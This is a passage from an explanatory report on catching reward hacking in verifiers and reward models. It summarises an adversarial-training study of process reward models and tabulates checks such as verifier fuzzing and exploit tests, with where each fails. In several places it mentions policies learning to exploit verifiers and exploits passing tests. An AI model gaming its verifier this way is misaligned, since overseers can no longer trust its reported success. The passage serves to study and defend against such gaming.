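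In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) updated a verifier without new human labels. The verifier was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and it trained against a generator that altered correct steps. The generator received +1 if it made a step wrong and the verifier accepted it, 0 if the verifier caught the error, and −1 if the step was still correct. The verifier received +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each mistake. Each model therefore trained on problems that became harder as the other improved.

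When the finished verifier guided other models through mathematics problems, their accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing verifier, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike those in training. Juneja and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the verifier's scores would learn to exploit the verifier.

The method needs no new labels because the training problems came with full written solutions. A program compared each altered step's wording, numbers and order of operations with the original to decide whether the step was wrong. It can misjudge a valid step written in an unusual way. Because the generator starts from correct steps, the verifier may get few examples of solutions that start with an error and follow consistently from it.

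### Where each check runs out

| Check | Added information | Errors found | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing a verifier | Outputs with known correctness | Wrong outputs of the listed kinds that it accepts | Kinds that nobody listed, or wrong labels |
| Searching for reward-model biases | A second model's preferences | Features that only the reward model likes | Biases that both models share |
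| Running a repair test on a reference solution and an exploit | The behaviour of a trusted solution | Tests that fail correct work or pass the exploit | Mistakes in the reference solution |
| Making the judge answer first | The judge's own solution | Plausible wrong answers | Problems the judge can't solve |
| Projected audit correction | Labels for some accepted outputs | Exploits similar to those audited | Rare or dissimilar exploits, or wrong labels |
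| Equivalent restatement | A change that should leave an answer valid | Outputs tied to particular names or values | Mistakes that the change doesn't affect |
| Revising the judge with human scores | Human verdicts on new outputs | Judge errors that appear as the policy changes | Mistakes that the reviewers share |
| Training a verifier against a generator | Reference solutions and altered steps | Subtle mistakes in single steps | Mistakes the generator doesn't produce or the labelling program misjudges |
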